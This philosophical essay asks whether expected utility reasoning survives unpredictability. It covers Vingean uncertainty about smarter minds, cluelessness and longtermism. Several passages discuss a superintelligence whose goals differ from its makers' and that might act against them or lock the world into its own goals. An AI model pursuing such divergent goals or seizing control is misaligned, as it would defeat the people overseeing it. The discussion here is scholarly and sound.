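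Hanson disputed Vinge's comparison of people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. He argued that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have a general language and sciences that study many sorts of minds, so he thought we can understand a good deal about minds more capable than ours. He expected our view of the future to fade gradually rather than end abruptly.

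In the open discussion, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated how much the comparison with lower animals should discourage us. Hal Finney observed that even insects have a crude but working model of humans. A butterfly treats any large animal as a threat and flies away, which is usually the right response to a person with a net. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside us. Finney inferred that we might predict some aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding posthuman thought.

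His examples also show that a crude model of a stronger mind can handle most encounters with it and still miss the ones that matter most. The butterfly responds correctly to a hand reaching for it, but its model includes nothing like a farmer spraying the field or a council building on the meadow. Those decisions affect the number of butterflies far more than nets do.

In his replies, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, although his intuition still favoured the stronger claim. He was content to defend a milder one, that progress in a world with superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable". Vinge even ranked several ways the transition might happen by probability, putting a very rapid change driven by networks of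 small devices first and a failure to get beyond the limits of software engineering second.

That ranking concerns how the Singularity arrives, so it is consistent with near-total ignorance about what follows. But the milder claim does not threaten expected utility theory, which has always allowed for agents who understand little. Seven years later, Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, still called what comes after the Singularity "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier advances. He advised his audience to work out several credible scenarios, but acknowledged that these would not cover every surprise. An expected utility maximiser would have to assign a value to the surprises too, perhaps through a catch-all.

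### Knowing the result without the moves

In 1998, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later worked on the design of safe AI, was among those who thought the Singularity impossible to model. Ten years later he wrote the best-known defence of prediction, *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences). In it, he believes that Kasparov is a better chess player than some ordinary grandmaster, but his own chess is too weak to tell them apart. If asked to predict either player's next move, he would name whatever move looked best to him. He therefore asks what he expects to see if his belief is true.

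Someone who expects Kasparov to win a chess game predicts that it will probably end in one of the enormous number of positions in which Kasparov has won. They don't predict which pieces will be left on the board or where they will stand. The prediction is vague, but a loss or a draw would count against it.

Yudkowsky's other example is being driven to the airport by a friend in a city he doesn't know. At each junction, he can't tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived on the other side of the city and all the turns were different.

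Predicting where a drive will end without predicting the route is unlike most forecasting. To predict where the planets will be in a century, an astronomer starts from where they are now and runs a model forward. Some problems have a shortcut. If somebody turns a coin over every minute, we can say which side will face up after a hundred minutes without imagining a hundred turns, but the shortcut also gives the answer for every minute in between. Yudkowsky's model of his friend's drive gives him only the destination. It requires knowing that his friend wants to reach the airport, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough to do so.

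These facts are enough because someone with a goal corrects for accidents. If roadworks close a street, the friend takes another. In Lenman's story about the bandit, small differences grow until they change who is alive, but a competent driver cancels them out, since every detour still leads to the airport. So a powerful mind with a known goal could make some features of the distant future easier to predict than they would be without it. As an agent becomes more intelligent, we grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about what they will achieve, a state of belief Arbital calls "Vingean uncertainty."

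A belief about the result of a game is more than a summary of beliefs about the moves. Arbital shows this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a forecaster assigns a probability to every legal move. RandomBlue chooses its moves at random, using the probabilities she would assign in the same position. In any position, she has the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's. But she expects to lose to Deep Blue and may well expect to beat RandomBlue.

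Suppose that in each position the forecaster gives a total probability of 5 percent to moves that look to her like fatal blunders. Over a game of forty moves, RandomBlue avoids all of them with a probability of 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent, so it will probably make a losing move at some point. She gives Deep Blue the same 5 percent, but because a move she considers a blunder may actually be strong and Deep Blue may have seen why.

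She therefore reacts differently to surprising moves from the two opponents. When RandomBlue plays a move she thought unlikely, she assumes the random draw produced a bad move, and she expects to win sooner. When Deep Blue does so, she knows its search rated that move above all the others, including the one she thought best. She concludes that she has overlooked something and that her position is worse than she believed.

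Supporters of this defence do not always mention that it leaves the forecaster with conflicting beliefs. The moves of a chess game settle its result, so two players who have the same probability of making each move in every position must also have the same probability of winning against a given opponent. A perfect reasoner could not hold the forecaster's beliefs, because she would trace out every possible game and see the conflict. Arbital accepts this and attributes the difference to the forecaster's lack of "logical omniscience", the ability to see everything that follows from what one believes. But Savage's theory assumes an agent who has that ability, so his theorem gives the forecaster no way to choose which of her conflicting beliefs to use when she calculates an expected utility.

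She should surely use her belief about the result. Strong players have beaten weak ones in a great many games, whereas her own judgement of individual moves is poor. This is a good reason, but it comes from experience with chess players, not from the axioms. We would have no such record for a mind unlike any that has existed, acting in the world at large.

### Whether to delegate

An agent can make some decisions under Vingean uncertainty. Suppose a weak chess player has an important game to play. His own plan gives him a 10 percent chance of winning. He can instead hand the game to a much stronger player, who wins 95 percent of the games she tries to win. He assigns probability p to her trying to win for him, and otherwise expects her to make sure he loses. These numbers are invented.

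If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, delegating has an expected utility of 0.95p, and his own plan has an expected utility of 0.10. He should delegate if p is greater than 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. He can be nearly 90 percent sure that she is working against him and still do better by letting her play, because he has only a 10 percent chance of winning by himself.

The answer changes if an opponent with that much power could do worse than lose him the game. Let her opposition cost him L, measured in units of what a win is worth. Delegating now has an expected utility of 0.95p − L(1 − p), and it beats his own plan if

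p > (0.10 + L) / (0.95 + L)

| Cost of her opposition (L) | Delegate if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.564 |
| 10 | 0.922 |
| 100 | 0.992 |

He needs to know how likely she is to be on his side, how well she plays, and how much harm she could do, but he does not need to forecast any of her moves. In cases like this, the unpredictability of a smarter agent's moves is no objection to maximising expected utility.

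As the stronger player improves, the decision depends less on doubts about her ability and more on doubts about her aims. If L is 10 in the formula, raising her chance of winning from 95 to 100 percent lowers the threshold only from 0.922 to 0.918. More skill would probably also raise L, since a stronger opponent can do more damage.

Suppose his evidence about her loyalty is poor, and he can justify only that p is between 0.6 and 0.95. If L is 0 or 1, he should delegate, because every value in that range is above the threshold. If L is 100, he should play the game himself, because every value is below it. The range leaves the decision open only if L is between about 1.2 and 16. Whether an agent needs a precise probability therefore depends on the stakes, and the agent can sometimes work out that a range is enough.

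### Evidence about goals

Deep Blue's programmers knew what it was trying to do because they had written the criterion it used to choose moves. Developers of current AI systems instead shape a system's goals indirectly through training, and must infer those goals from its behaviour and a partial understanding of its inner workings.

An observer can learn a lot about an intelligent agent without knowing what it wants. Arbital uses a thought experiment in which we find a huge, well-designed alien machine. Its metal pipes are rigid enough to keep their shape, and its superconducting cables carry energy efficiently between parts. We could infer that its makers were highly intelligent and that the energy was useful to them, even if we had no idea what they used it for. Many different goals require energy, so we may be surer of an agent's methods than of its purpose.

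That kind of knowledge supports some predictions, such as that the machine's makers would gather more energy if they ran short. But it doesn't help much in predicting the value of the result. A passenger who sees the driver stop for petrol can infer that the driver means to travel some distance, but not whether they are going to the airport.

We might try to infer an agent's goal from what it has achieved so far. Arbital suggests that if a short description covers the results of its past actions, we may guess that it aims at such results and will produce more of them. But several goals can fit the same record and lead to different behaviour once the agent has new options.

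In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and he describes the results through the humans' memoirs. In one memoir, the humans feel deep satisfaction when they kill an anteater that threatens a colony. As long as they can only hunt the anteaters they come across, this looks just like a wish to protect ants. After inventing farming, however, they breed anteaters across much of the land, release them one at a time beside the colonies, and spear them at the last moment. Sometimes they are too slow and many ants die. The ants could not have foreseen any of this from the humans' earlier conduct, or understood it afterwards.

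Someone who builds a smarter successor is better placed than the ants, because she can examine its design. She cannot list the successor's actions and check each one, so she must establish something general, such as that it will have good grounds for thinking any action it takes is safe. Arbital calls this kind of reasoning "Vingean reflection". In *Vingean Reflection*, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discuss how to make this trust in a successor precise.

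Even the simplest version of the problem has a mathematical obstacle. Suppose an agent acts only when a formal system of logic proves that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that does the same. To approve the successor in advance, the agent would like to prove that anything the system proves is true. Löb's theorem shows that a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. If it could prove this for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor can only approve one whose system is weaker still.

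An agent might settle for a high probability of safety instead of a proof. She then has to explain where that probability comes from, which is the same problem the weak chess player faces. Even with a solution, showing that a successor will reason reliably towards the same goal doesn't help if the goal was wrong to begin with.

### Options the weaker mind cannot imagine

Chess is also a favourable case because its rules divide all final positions into wins, draws and losses, and even the smartest player can't bring about a fourth kind of result. Outside games, there is no such list of possible results. Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would probably have options that humans could not have dreamed of and that would fit our concepts awkwardly at best. He writes about ants because he can't give a direct example, since a human would already have thought of any option he could describe.

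He sets aside whether the ants could get the humans to obey and asks what the ants should request, judged by their own concepts rather than by what we think is good for them. If they ask for help only with tasks that ants understand, the humans build bridges and drive off anteaters but never study disease, and the colonies die when an infection arrives. If the humans may study but must otherwise act as before, they identify the fungus responsible, but the ants still die. If the humans may only give information, they can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infection. In another memoir, the humans may act on their own theories as long as the ants would recognise the actions. They lead sick ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

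Each restriction makes the humans easier to predict by removing most of what makes them useful. Looser instructions cause other problems. In one version, the ants declare the structure of their colonies sacred and let the humans change anything else. The humans fill the galaxy with laboratories for protecting ants on Earth, and never ask whether the ants would have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills.

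In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. After much controversy, the council decides to put some ants on spaceships that travel close to the speed of light. Time passes more slowly on board, so these ants see other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that it means anything to ask whether this is good for the ants by their own standards, because an ant that could understand the option would no longer be the kind of creature ants are.

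This goes further than Paul's problem about parenthood. A prospective parent does not know how much she will value having a child, but there will be an answer, and other parents can give her some idea of it. If Conitzer is right, the weaker mind may have no utility for some outcomes, not even an unknown one. An agent with a complete and accurate forecast of the world after superintelligence would then still be unable to calculate expected utility. The defence based on airports and chess does not solve this problem, because it assumes that the passenger wants to go to the airport.

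Hanson's reply about goldfish also applies to the claim that a superintelligence would be as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, because we can understand explanations and ants cannot. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 discussion, compared humans and greater minds to computers with small and large memories. Both computers can in principle run the same programs. On this view, a patient and open-minded person could understand anything a superintelligence thought, given enough time and data.

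Conitzer considers the possibility that humans could learn to understand everything important, but he does not see how anyone could be confident of this. As evidence against it, he notes that we still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its development. This example is weaker than it looks, because physicists use quantum theory to make extremely accurate predictions, and someone deciding whether to fund a quantum computer can value the likely results without intuitively understanding what the particles are doing.

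Even if Hanson and Sullivan are right, they have shown only that we could understand the new options once someone explained them. To calculate expected utility, an agent needs an estimate when she chooses. A person deciding whether to help build a superintelligence can't use explanations it will give later. At most, she can use her confidence that she would approve of the outcome if she understood it, much as Mary relies on other visitors' reports about the Mystery Closet. But Mary can ask people who have no reason to deceive her, whereas the only informed source about this outcome would be the superintelligence, and whether to trust it is part of the decision.

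Some people may hope that a superintelligence would discover what is truly right and do it. Conitzer notes that this depends on whether there are facts about right and wrong, independent of what anyone wants. Even if there are, an agent who counts on this would have to want what is right, whatever it turned out to be. Conitzer imagines learning that it is right to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. Someone who would object to that cannot assign the future a high utility on the grounds that a superintelligence will do what is right.

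### Putting numbers on the far side

Some writers calculate expected utility anyway. Bostrom, for example, has recently written about when it would be best to develop superintelligence. Any such calculation needs a value for success, a value for failure and a probability for each.

In a simple version with invented numbers, a person can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence. If it arrives and goes well, medicine improves so much that she can expect to live another 1,000. If it goes badly, she dies at once. Counting only her own years of life, she should want it if the chance of success is above 40/1,000, or 4 percent, so even a 95 percent chance of death would be acceptable.

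The result does not depend on the exact length of the good life. If success brought only 400 years, the required chance of success would rise to 10 percent, and most people's choice would be the same. Such calculations are therefore useful even to an agent who can't predict life after superintelligence in any detail but may still be justified in thinking that it would be many times longer than life today.

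But the calculation allows only two outcomes, and neither is worse than death. If there is also a 10 percent chance of a thousand years as bad as the good years are good, the required chance of success rises from 4 percent to 14 percent. If the chance of such a life is 30 percent, the required chance of success rises to 34 percent. The probability of such outcomes depends on the superintelligence's goals, on which the evidence is thinnest, and the two-outcome calculation implicitly sets that probability to zero.

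It also values a year of life after superintelligence the same as a year now. Vinge gave a reason to doubt this in 1993. He thought that a mind whose capacity stayed the same would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years. To avoid this it would have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling the greater mind could have with the one it had been. If a person's later centuries belong to a being she could not understand and might not care about, multiplying her years by the value of a year today assumes an answer to the question that Vinge and Conitzer say she can't answer.

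## Whether unknown effects cancel out or fade

In the running example, act A is better than act B by 3.6 + 0.1(x − y), where x and y are the average values of what A and B lead to past the prediction horizon. An agent who can show that x − y is zero, or close to it, can choose A without forecasting anything. She might argue that unknown effects are as likely to favour one act as the other, so they cancel, or that any difference an act makes will fade before it adds up to much.

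### What cancels

The unforeseeable effects of an act don't balance out just because there are many of them, some good and some bad. Greaves explains why. Suppose that an act has many unforeseeable effects, and that each makes the world better or worse by one unit, independently and with equal probability. Their running total is a random walk, like the position of someone who tosses a coin before every step to decide between left and right. The walker's average distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 steps it is about 8, and after 10,000 steps about 80. Good and bad effects partly offset each other, but the amount left over grows on average as effects accumulate, and it soon exceeds the value of helping someone across a road.

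The walker's average position, however, stays at zero no matter how long the walk lasts, because left and right are equally likely. Expected utility depends on this average, so an agent can be nearly certain that her choice will make an enormous difference to the far future and still give that difference an expected value of zero.

The agent needs a reason to treat the two directions as equally likely. Greaves considers an unforeseeable result, such as an additional murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. We can invent a story in which helping the old lady leads to the dictator and leaving her to cross alone does not. If we swap the two acts, the new story is exactly as plausible. If the agent gives both stories the same probability, the dictator contributes equally to x and y. The same is true of every other result of this kind, so x − y is zero and only the foreseeable difference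 determines which act has the higher expected utility.

### Dividing up the possibilities

This argument uses a form of the principle of indifference, which Lenman rejected because its answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities, as with Savage's urn. In Greaves's example, we know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf and that each cover has a single colour. The chance of red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but if each colour is a separate possibility, it is one divided by the number of colours, and nothing determines whether turquoise counts as a separate colour.

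The principle of indifference causes even more trouble when applied to quantities. Suppose, with invented numbers, we know only that a civilisation's yearly risk of destruction is constant and lies between one in a thousand and one in a million. Its average lifetime is then between a thousand and a million years. If we treat every average lifetime in this range as equally likely, we should expect the civilisation to last about 500,000 years. If we treat every level of risk as equally likely, we should expect about 6,900 years. Both answers come from applying the principle to the same lack of evidence, and one is over seventy times the other.

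Greaves thinks many philosophers go too far when they conclude that we should give up the principle altogether. Medical researchers usually analyse a trial by starting from probabilities that favour no particular result, and a patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no reason to believe what her doctor tells her about a test. Without the principle, we also could not object to someone who was 90 percent confident that helping the old lady leads to the better future but admitted he had no reason to be. Greaves infers that some restricted version of the principle is true, though she concedes that nobody knows how to state it for most cases.

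Her argument about the old lady doesn't need a general statement, because it doesn't require us to divide up the possible futures. People who expect civilisation to last 500,000 years and people who expect 6,900 disagree about both x and y, but they can agree that x equals y, because swapping the acts leaves their evidence unchanged. This is a good answer to Lenman, but it works only when the evidence about effects past the horizon is exactly the same for both acts.

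### Reasons on both sides

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's "simple" cluelessness. In "complex" cluelessness, the agent has some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of A tend to be substantially better than those of B, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives away insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because there is good evidence that nets prevent the deaths of young children. They count the years of life that those children gain, but not everything that follows. Each child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years and may later have children. Parents may also decide to have fewer children when fewer die, and it is hard to estimate how many fewer. There are serious arguments both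 that a larger population would be good for the world and that it would be bad. Greaves also mentions Emily Clough's concern that if foreigners pay for basic healthcare, governments in poor countries may provide less of it and their citizens may stop demanding it.

Exchanging the acts now changes the evidence. We have specific reasons to think that buying nets affects population, but not the same reasons to think that donating to an orchestra does. The arguments that the world has too many people also rest on different facts from the arguments that it has too few, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had equal force. Greaves points out that no plausible principle requires us to be 50 percent confident of a claim whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

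Whether the balance is exact matters a great deal. Let A be buying nets, and suppose its consequences past the horizon are either 1,000 better than B's or 1,000 worse. If q is the probability that they are better, A's expected utility exceeds B's by 3.6 + 1,000(2q − 1).

| Probability that A's far consequences are better (q) | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 13.6 |
| 0.50 | 3.6 |
| 0.48 | −0.4 |
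| 0.45 | −6.4 |

If q is exactly 50 percent, the far consequences cancel in expectation and the choice depends only on the children's lives. If q is 48 percent, B is better. If the stakes are a million instead of 1,000, B is better whenever q is below 49.998 percent. Not knowing which way the effect goes is compatible with any of these values, but the effect is zero in expectation only if q is exactly 50 percent.

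People who say that the considerations balance rarely act as if they believe it. If the balance were exact, a single mildly persuasive article about fertility would tip it, and they should then have a definite view about whether to expect the distant consequences to be good or bad overall. Most of us would be as unsure after reading the article as before.

In *The Cluelessness Objection*, Chappell replies that unknown consequences give us no reason to prefer either act, and he extends this reply to complex cases. On this view, saving a child remains good until somebody shows how to revise that judgement. But we can read the arguments about population, even though we don't have a way to weigh them. If we set them aside, we are ignoring reasons we have, which needs more defence than ignoring reasons nobody could have.

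A commenter on *I can't conveniently assume good and bad unknown unknowns 'cancel out'* suggests instead that if the considerations we know about are something like a random sample of all considerations, the rest will tend to favour the same option. Judging by the foreseeable consequences would then give the right answer more often than not, though in some choices only barely. This would help the defender even more than cancellation does, because x − y would be positive whenever the foreseeable consequences favour A. But we are most likely to think of effects that are close in time and easy to measure, and we have no reason to suppose that these are typical of effects over a thousand years.

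It is also unclear how many choices are simple. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is more of a problem than she believes. Greaves herself says complex cases are everywhere. Helping the old lady may slightly strengthen a habit of helping strangers, and an evening at the pub may strengthen a friendship or a taste for drink. These are systematic tendencies, and nobody has traced them across centuries. If they count, cancellation removes only the random part of x − y, such as the effects of a few seconds' delay on who is conceived. A defender can reply that these tendencies are so weak that their effects will be gone in fifty years, but that reply relies on effects fading rather than cancelling out.

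### How long a difference lasts

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1973 that we usually needn't consider very remote consequences, because they approach zero like the furthest ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects this as a claim about what actually happens. An act that changes who is born affects more people with each generation.

The expected effects of an act may still fade. Suppose a campaign persuades a country to outlaw some form of cruelty, and three centuries later a revolution replaces all the country's laws. Because of the campaign, different people are alive after the revolution. But the campaigner has no reason to expect them to be better or worse off than the people who would otherwise have lived. From then on, the argument about exchanging acts applies, and the contributions to x and y are equal. So the defence from fading depends on cancellation for everything that happens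 after the difference has gone.

How much the difference is worth depends on how long it lasts. If the chance that something erases it is the same each year, r, it lasts 1/r years on average. A yearly chance of 1 percent means it lasts 100 years on average, and 0.01 percent means 10,000. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that choosing B makes every year past the horizon better by 0.1 for as long as the difference lasts.

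| Yearly chance of erasure | Average life in years | y − x | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | −6.4 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1,000 | −96.4 |

The ranking changes when the yearly chance is about 0.28 percent. All the effects fade in all three rows, but A stays ahead only in the first row, where they fade fast enough.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney (2023) does a calculation of this kind for a real choice. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our acts might affect the very distant future. To test it, he compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is to fund public health programmes in poor countries, which would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 healthy years by his count. The other is to fund research on preventing pandemics, in the hope of averting a catastrophe that would end civilisation.

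The research has value only while the world's condition still depends on it. Tarsney calls anything that ends this dependence an "exogenous nullifying event". A later war might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or, if civilisation had perished without the research, a new one might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere. He assumes that the yearly chance r of such an event is constant after the first thousand years. When he is unsure about an empirical matter, he generally picks the assumption less favourable to longtermism.

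Tarsney also needs the probability p that the money makes the difference between survival and catastrophe. He notes that $1 million pays for about 20,000 hours of work. If five billion people work full-time for the next thousand years, they will work 10 million billion hours, so the money buys two trillionths of that total. He sets p at a hundredth of this fraction, or two in a hundred trillion. In effect, this assumes that all of humanity's work for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point.

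In one version of his model, humanity never leaves Earth and stops growing. The expected value of the research is then p × v / r, where v is the value of one year of civilisation. If v is six billion healthy years, which reproduces his result, the research gains 0.00012 healthy years for each year that the difference lasts. The difference must last about 83 million years on average to match the 10,000 healthy years from public health, so r must be below roughly 1.2 in a hundred million. According to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, a civilisation confined to Earth probably faces larger risks than that.

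In another version, people settle other star systems, spreading outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. They occupy a sphere whose radius grows steadily, so the number of stars in it grows with the cube of time. This makes late years worth far more than early ones, so a lower r matters much more. If we ignore complications such as the edge of the galaxy, cutting r to a tenth multiplies the expected value of the research by about 10,000, compared with 10 if everyone stays on Earth. The research is better than public health if r is below about 0.000135, which means an average life of some 7,400 years. Tarsney thinks this value of r is near the high end of what is plausible, so longtermism probably still holds in this version.

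The answer is also very sensitive to p. Tarsney mentions an estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. This implies a p of at least one in ten million, about five million times Tarsney's own figure. With that p in the Earth-bound formula, the research has the higher expected value whenever r is below 6 percent, and a difference that lasts 17 years is enough. Tarsney warns against taking any of these estimates too seriously.

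Doubt about r strengthens the case for the far future. Imagine someone who is 99 percent sure that the yearly chance of erasure is 1 percent, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is only one in a million. She should expect the difference to last 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099 years, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility she considers unlikely. Similarly, in Tarsney's model, if there is one chance in a thousand that humanity spreads to the stars, and small chances that r is very low and that each star supports a vast number of lives, the research comes out more than a hundred billion times better than public health.

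An agent can therefore dismiss the far future on the grounds that effects fade only if she is almost certain that none of them last. Many philosophers will see this as a reason to distrust expected utility when tiny probabilities of enormous values determine the result. That objection is serious, but it differs from the claim that the probabilities don't exist. Tarsney assumes that rational agents have precise probabilities, so he can't use his model to answer a critic who says that nobody has a justified value for r or p. The critic can still use the model to find which values would make a difference. If every value her evidence allowed were on the same side of the threshold, she wouldn't need to choose between them, but the estimates above fall on both sides.

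### Washing out over a billion years

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel argues that expected effects a billion or more years from now should have no influence on our decisions. Part of his argument is that if there is any chance that the universe lasts forever and every act has infinitely many good and bad effects, the expected value of any act includes an infinite gain minus an infinite loss, which is undefined. As with the Pasadena game, the problem is in adding up the values, so it would arise even for someone who knew all the probabilities.

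Schwitzgebel also argues that we can't tell which acts would be good for the world on such a scale, and he supports this with arguments for acts that nobody would recommend. Suppose that a nuclear war has a 5 percent chance of wiping out humanity, but that any survivors become more careful, which lowers the risk of extinction from 2 percent per century to 1.9 percent. Humanity's chance of surviving the next 10,000 years is then 13.3 percent without the war and 14.0 percent with it. Schwitzgebel doesn't favour nuclear war, but he thinks that stories in which reducing the risk of extinction benefits the world for a billion years are no better supported than this one. He thinks we believe them because we like them.

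The nuclear example is less balanced than it looks, because it requires the lesson to last for ten thousand years, and people forget wars quickly. If survivors stayed careful for only a thousand years, the war would lower their chances. But Schwitzgebel needs only to show that we have no reliable way of comparing his stories with their rivals, even if some of his details are less plausible, and that is hard to dispute over a billion years.

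Schwitzgebel's remaining argument is that the expected effects would be negligible even if we knew their direction. An act can benefit people in a billion years only if a chain of events connects them, and any break in the chain ends the act's influence. If the chance of a break is 50 percent per century, the chance that the chain holds for a billion years is less than 1 in 10^1,000,000. He then makes more generous assumptions, granting a 1 percent chance that, if we survive the next 10,000 years, we will nearly eliminate the risk of extinction and make good values permanent. In that case, even if the chance of a break falls to 1 percent per million years, the chain has a 0.004 percent chance of holding for a billion years.

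These products become so small because he applies the same rate of breakage to every period. Someone who isn't sure of the rate will get a very different answer. If she thinks there is one chance in a million that the yearly risk will settle at one in a billion, then the probability that the chain lasts a billion years is at least one in 2.7 million, however high the risk is in the other cases. She must still multiply this by the small chance that her own act mattered. But the probability is far larger than one in a number with a million zeros, and a large enough future could make up for how small it is. Schwitzgebel says that he isn't committed to particular odds. He also concedes that if we could obliterate the Earth, we could reasonably think that doing so would make the distant future worse.

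In any case, his conclusion does little to help a defender of expected utility. He thinks we should make humble guesses about the next thousand years, and that at some point between a thousand and a billion years, unpredictable effects swamp our acts so much that we should stop counting consequences. But an agent can have a lot at stake within a thousand years and no idea which act is better. In the running example, the far consequences need only favour B by 36.

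### Locking a difference in

Some longtermists, including the philosopher William MacAskill, think that people alive now may be able to create conditions that last for an extremely long time. If humanity spread to many independent star systems, no single catastrophe could destroy all of it. A world government might use AI to enforce a fixed set of values. Most tyrannies depend on soldiers and police who may refuse to obey, but rulers with machine forces would not have this worry. Bostrom's attractors, in which a superintelligence holds the world to its own goals, would be the extreme case. If any of this is possible, r could become very small, and the difference would hardly fade.

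According to Tarsney, such a difference is worth much only if it matters, someone can bring it about, and it lasts. Making a difference that lasts is easy if it doesn't have to matter. Tarsney observes that anyone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years, but nobody will be better off for it. The alternative must also be one that would have lasted. If a country would have adopted a good constitution fifty years later anyway, someone who secures it today has gained only fifty years, even if the constitution stands for ten thousand.

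Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could lock in values for a billion years. A system rigid enough to resist change might fail to respond to a new danger, making extinction more likely, and he doesn't expect creative and intelligent descendants to remain bound by our opinions. These doubts are reasonable for a billion years but weaker for a thousand, and they don't justify a probability of zero for either.

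Under lock-in, the world settles into a fixed condition, so an agent who can value one year of it can value the rest. But she must still know which act makes the good conditions more likely than the bad ones. Stronger international institutions might prevent a catastrophic war and so protect a free and prosperous world. They might also give a future tyrant control of the whole planet, with no rival to overthrow him. The agent again faces complex cluelessness, with much higher stakes because the effects of a mistake would not fade.

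### How far forecasts have reached

Studies of forecasting provide some evidence about how quickly accuracy falls as people predict further ahead. Between 1984 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts often did only slightly better than chance, and usually did worse than simple formulas that extended existing trends. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy declined towards chance five years out. Tarsney thinks Tetlock may be too pessimistic about his own data, since the experts' accuracy approached chance but remained significantly above it.

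Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined an easier forecasting task, predicting things that change slowly and seldom. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists had estimated the risk of such changes over 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were better at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not shifts in national boundaries. Tetlock and colleagues start from the view that predictability tends to decline with time, but faster for some subjects than for others. If that is right, an agent has many prediction horizons, and the one that matters depends on what would make her acts better or worse.

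Accurate forecasts about slow-changing subjects are easy to overrate. Suppose that two borders in a hundred change over 25 years. Someone who predicts that none will change will be right 98 times out of 100 without knowing anything about the countries. An agent deciding what to do also needs to know what would change if she acted, and this forecaster gets that wrong.

In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence in old forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Some were impressive, such as a 1980 forecast that put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, when the true figure was about 6.1 billion. But many old forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong. Open Philanthropy adds that the information needed to check a precise forecast may no longer exist, for example because a government agency has stopped measuring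 the quantity. Because forecasters seldom stated probabilities, and it is hard to tell which of their questions were difficult, Muehlhauser drew only cautious conclusions. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that reach further than a century.

Even a perfect collection of past forecasts would not show how an action changes outcomes, which is what an expected utility maximiser most needs to know. We can check whether the population reached 6.35 billion, but not what it would have been if some donor in 1980 had spent her money differently, because only one of the two histories took place. For short-term effects, researchers get around this by comparing villages that received bed nets with villages that did not, but nobody can run that experiment for effects in the year 3000.

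### Better than chance

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023), Gregory Lewis argues that if people's rough guesses about complicated political questions beat chance, as he thinks they do, their rough guesses about the total consequences of an act probably do too. He is confident that donating to the Against Malaria Foundation has better immediate consequences than donating to Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. He also believes that its total consequences are better, but he is much less sure of his reasons, which are mostly what he calls poorly educated guesswork about matters such as economic growth.

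Lewis's evidence includes his own forecasts. In December 2017, a forecasting website asked whether another member of the European Union would schedule a referendum on leaving the union or the euro before 2019. Lewis knew little about the politics of most of the 27 countries involved, and he answered 10 percent without looking anything up. No country scheduled one, and his answer earned a Brier score of 0.02. The Brier score measures a forecast's squared error, and on the scale he uses, a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.5. Lewis averaged about 0.23 across all his forecasts, most of them on subjects he says he knows little about, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions.

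The most obvious problem for Lewis is that he got the 10 percent mainly from a base rate, or how often such things usually happen, and we have no base rate for the effects of population growth on civilisations over ten thousand years. Lewis replies that forecasters often have to go well beyond base rates. Anyone predicting in 2019 whether Mick Mulvaney would last the year as White House chief of staff had to decide how much weight to give anonymous reports that the president was unhappy with him. Lewis sees no difference in kind between this and weighing up the effects of malaria nets. But there is an important difference, because the forecaster learned within a year whether she had been right about Mulvaney, and could trust such reports more or less the next time. Nobody has ever had that sort of correction for a judgement about total consequences.

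Lewis is right that a slight advantage over chance would be enough. If the far consequences are equally large whichever act they favour, an agent who guesses their direction correctly 50.1 percent of the time does better on average by following her guess than by tossing a coin. She therefore only needs to guess better than chance, but her success with shorter-term questions doesn't settle whether she does.

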